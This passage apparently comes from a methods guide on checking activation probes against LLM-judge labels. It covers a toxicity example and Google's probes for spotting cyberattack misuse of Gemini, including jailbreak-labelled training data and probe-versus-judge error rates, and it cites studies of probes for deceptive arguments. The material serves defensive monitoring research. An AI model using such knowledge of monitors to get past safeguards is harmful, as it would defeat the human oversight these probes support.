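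Errors that the probe has copied from the judge don't show up this way, because the probe confidently gives the judge's answer and the residual is small. The researcher has to read the gold sample to find them. Suppose 60 of its 500 comments contain an identity term, and 26 of the 40 shared errors are among those 60. The probe and the judge are then wrong together on 43% of comments with an identity term and on 3% of the rest. With only 60 comments, the true rate for comments with an identity term could be from about 31% to 56%, but even the low end is about ten times the rate for other comments.

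### Length, keywords and text alone

A probe's score means more if simpler predictors can't match it. Length is an obvious predictor to test, since answer length alone rivalled the best hallucination detectors when the labels were based on word overlap. Nguyen and colleagues' test-detection probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. These results rule out length and special characters as shortcuts, but a classifier that can use every word in the prompt would be harder to beat.

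Suppose the researcher trains three simpler classifiers on the judge's labels, as she did the toxicity probe. A classifier that uses only comment length matches the judge on 56% of comments, one that uses a list of 50 swear words on 71%, and one that uses word frequencies on 91%. The probe's 95% now looks less impressive, although some overlap is legitimate because toxicity does have its own vocabulary.

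The 900 comments that the word classifier gets wrong are more informative. If the probe matches the judge on 600 of them, it must be using something besides individual words. The probe could still be picking up a habit of the judge that depends on context, such as treating sarcasm as abuse.

These comparisons need crude predictors, because a model computes its activations from the text, and a capable enough reader of the text could match any probe even if neither used a shortcut. Comparing a probe with a strong text-only judge instead tests whether the probe is worth having in practice, and the result depends on the judge. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), a study of probes for deceptive arguments, GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o mini at the same task, so a probe could look much better compared with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-4o.

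### Probes and judges in a deployed system

Google uses probes to watch for people trying to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their labels come from several sources:

- Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled short attack requests, along with "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks.
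- Samples of user traffic, mixed with training data for other purposes, count as harmless.
- Synthetic conversations that turn malicious count as attacks, and similar ones that stay harmless count as hard negatives.
- Known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, keep the label of the attack request that the team applied them to.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some attacks as stories. Because a rewrite might turn an attack into a harmless request, a judge model checked that the reply was at least as harmful as one that a Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

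The expert labels allow a fair comparison on short attacks and hard negatives because neither the probes nor the Gemini judges produced them. Labels taken from user traffic are less certain. The test set has 33,132 short prompts labeled harmless, and the team's chosen probe flags 0.7% of them, or about 230. If one in a thousand of these prompts were really an attack, up to 33 of the flags could be correct but counted as false alarms. Kramár and colleagues suspect that label errors explain some of the poor results on jailbreaks.

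They also had to remove overlap between training and test data. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 contained a short attack from the training data, which left 436 for a clean test.

The team summarised performance as a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. In an alternative version, false alarms counted fifty times as much.

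| Classifier | Weighted error | Error with alternative weights | False alarms, short hard negatives | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% | 6.7% | 33.9% |
| Chosen probe | 2.64% | 0.88% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% | 25.5% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.63% | 11.4% | 47.6% |

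The last two columns use the main weights. According to one passage in the paper, a probe outperforms all the language models, but in the paper's table Flash and Pro outperform every probe on the main measure. With the alternative weights, the chosen probe is ahead of both. The error bars are wide, so neither ranking is firm.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a judge model. In the best arrangement, the probe decided clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, which gave a lower error than using either one alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination of the two that had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

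### Versions, prompts and thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts for their judges. None beat the original on both missed attacks and false alarms, and most reduced one while increasing the other. A judge's prompt therefore works partly as a threshold, and a paper that omits the prompt is as incomplete as one that reports a classifier's labels without the cut-off.

For the toxicity probe, the researcher should record the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for converting replies into labels, and the date. Hartmann and colleagues recommend archiving these details with the scores. They released Perspective's scores with record identifiers instead of the comments, which limits the spread of abusive text and complies with the terms of the original datasets. They point to EleutherAI's public evaluation software as an example of versioning to follow.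 Each of its tasks has a version number that goes up when a change could alter results.

The archive should contain the judge's raw probabilities as well as its final labels. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping all the probabilities instead of only the top answer can affect the precision of a corrected estimate. The raw probabilities also let later researchers try another cut-off without rerunning the judge.

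Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to report every model and prompt they tried, and preferably to register these choices in advance. With only the models and a few of the prompts from their study, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect.

Good records let another team rerun the labeler or notice that its maker has changed it, but they don't make the labels correct.

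### What the checks cost

The main requirement is annotators' time. Three annotators who each spend 30 seconds on each of 700 comments need 17.5 hours in total. Training the word classifier takes minutes, and relabelling the comments with a second judge requires no annotators.

Narrowing a confidence interval takes many more gold labels, because its width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With a judge that is 90% accurate, narrowing the interval around the corrected estimate from 2.8 points either way to 2 would take about 970 gold labels, and narrowing it to 1 would take about 4,500. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such samples and warns that researchers who treat predictions as gold labels will collect too few real ones. A researcher with a small budget may learn more by testing for one suspected habit, such as how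 the labeler treats identity terms, than by measuring overall accuracy more precisely.

### When no gold labels can be trusted

Both corrections move an estimate towards the gold labels, whether or not those labels are right. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gold labels may be impossible to get in some settings. If annotators share the judge's prejudice against a dialect, the corrected score will precisely measure agreement with that prejudice. For some concepts, such as whether a model believes what it writes, people can't determine the right label from the text.

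The researcher can narrow the concept until people can check it. Annotators who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may still agree on whether it threatens violence or contains a slur, and she can test the probe on each of these narrower concepts. To study hidden beliefs, she can use models trained to give wrong answers by a known rule, as Mallen and colleagues did, although a method that works on these models may fail on an ordinary one.

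A researcher can also report the probe's accuracy against each group of annotators instead of a single score. If it is 91% against one group and 78% against another, the paper should give both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement. Without usable human labels, the study can claim only that the activations predict a particular judge's verdict under a particular prompt. The labeler swap, the residuals and the word classifier can still show how much that verdict depends on the choice of judge or on a few words.
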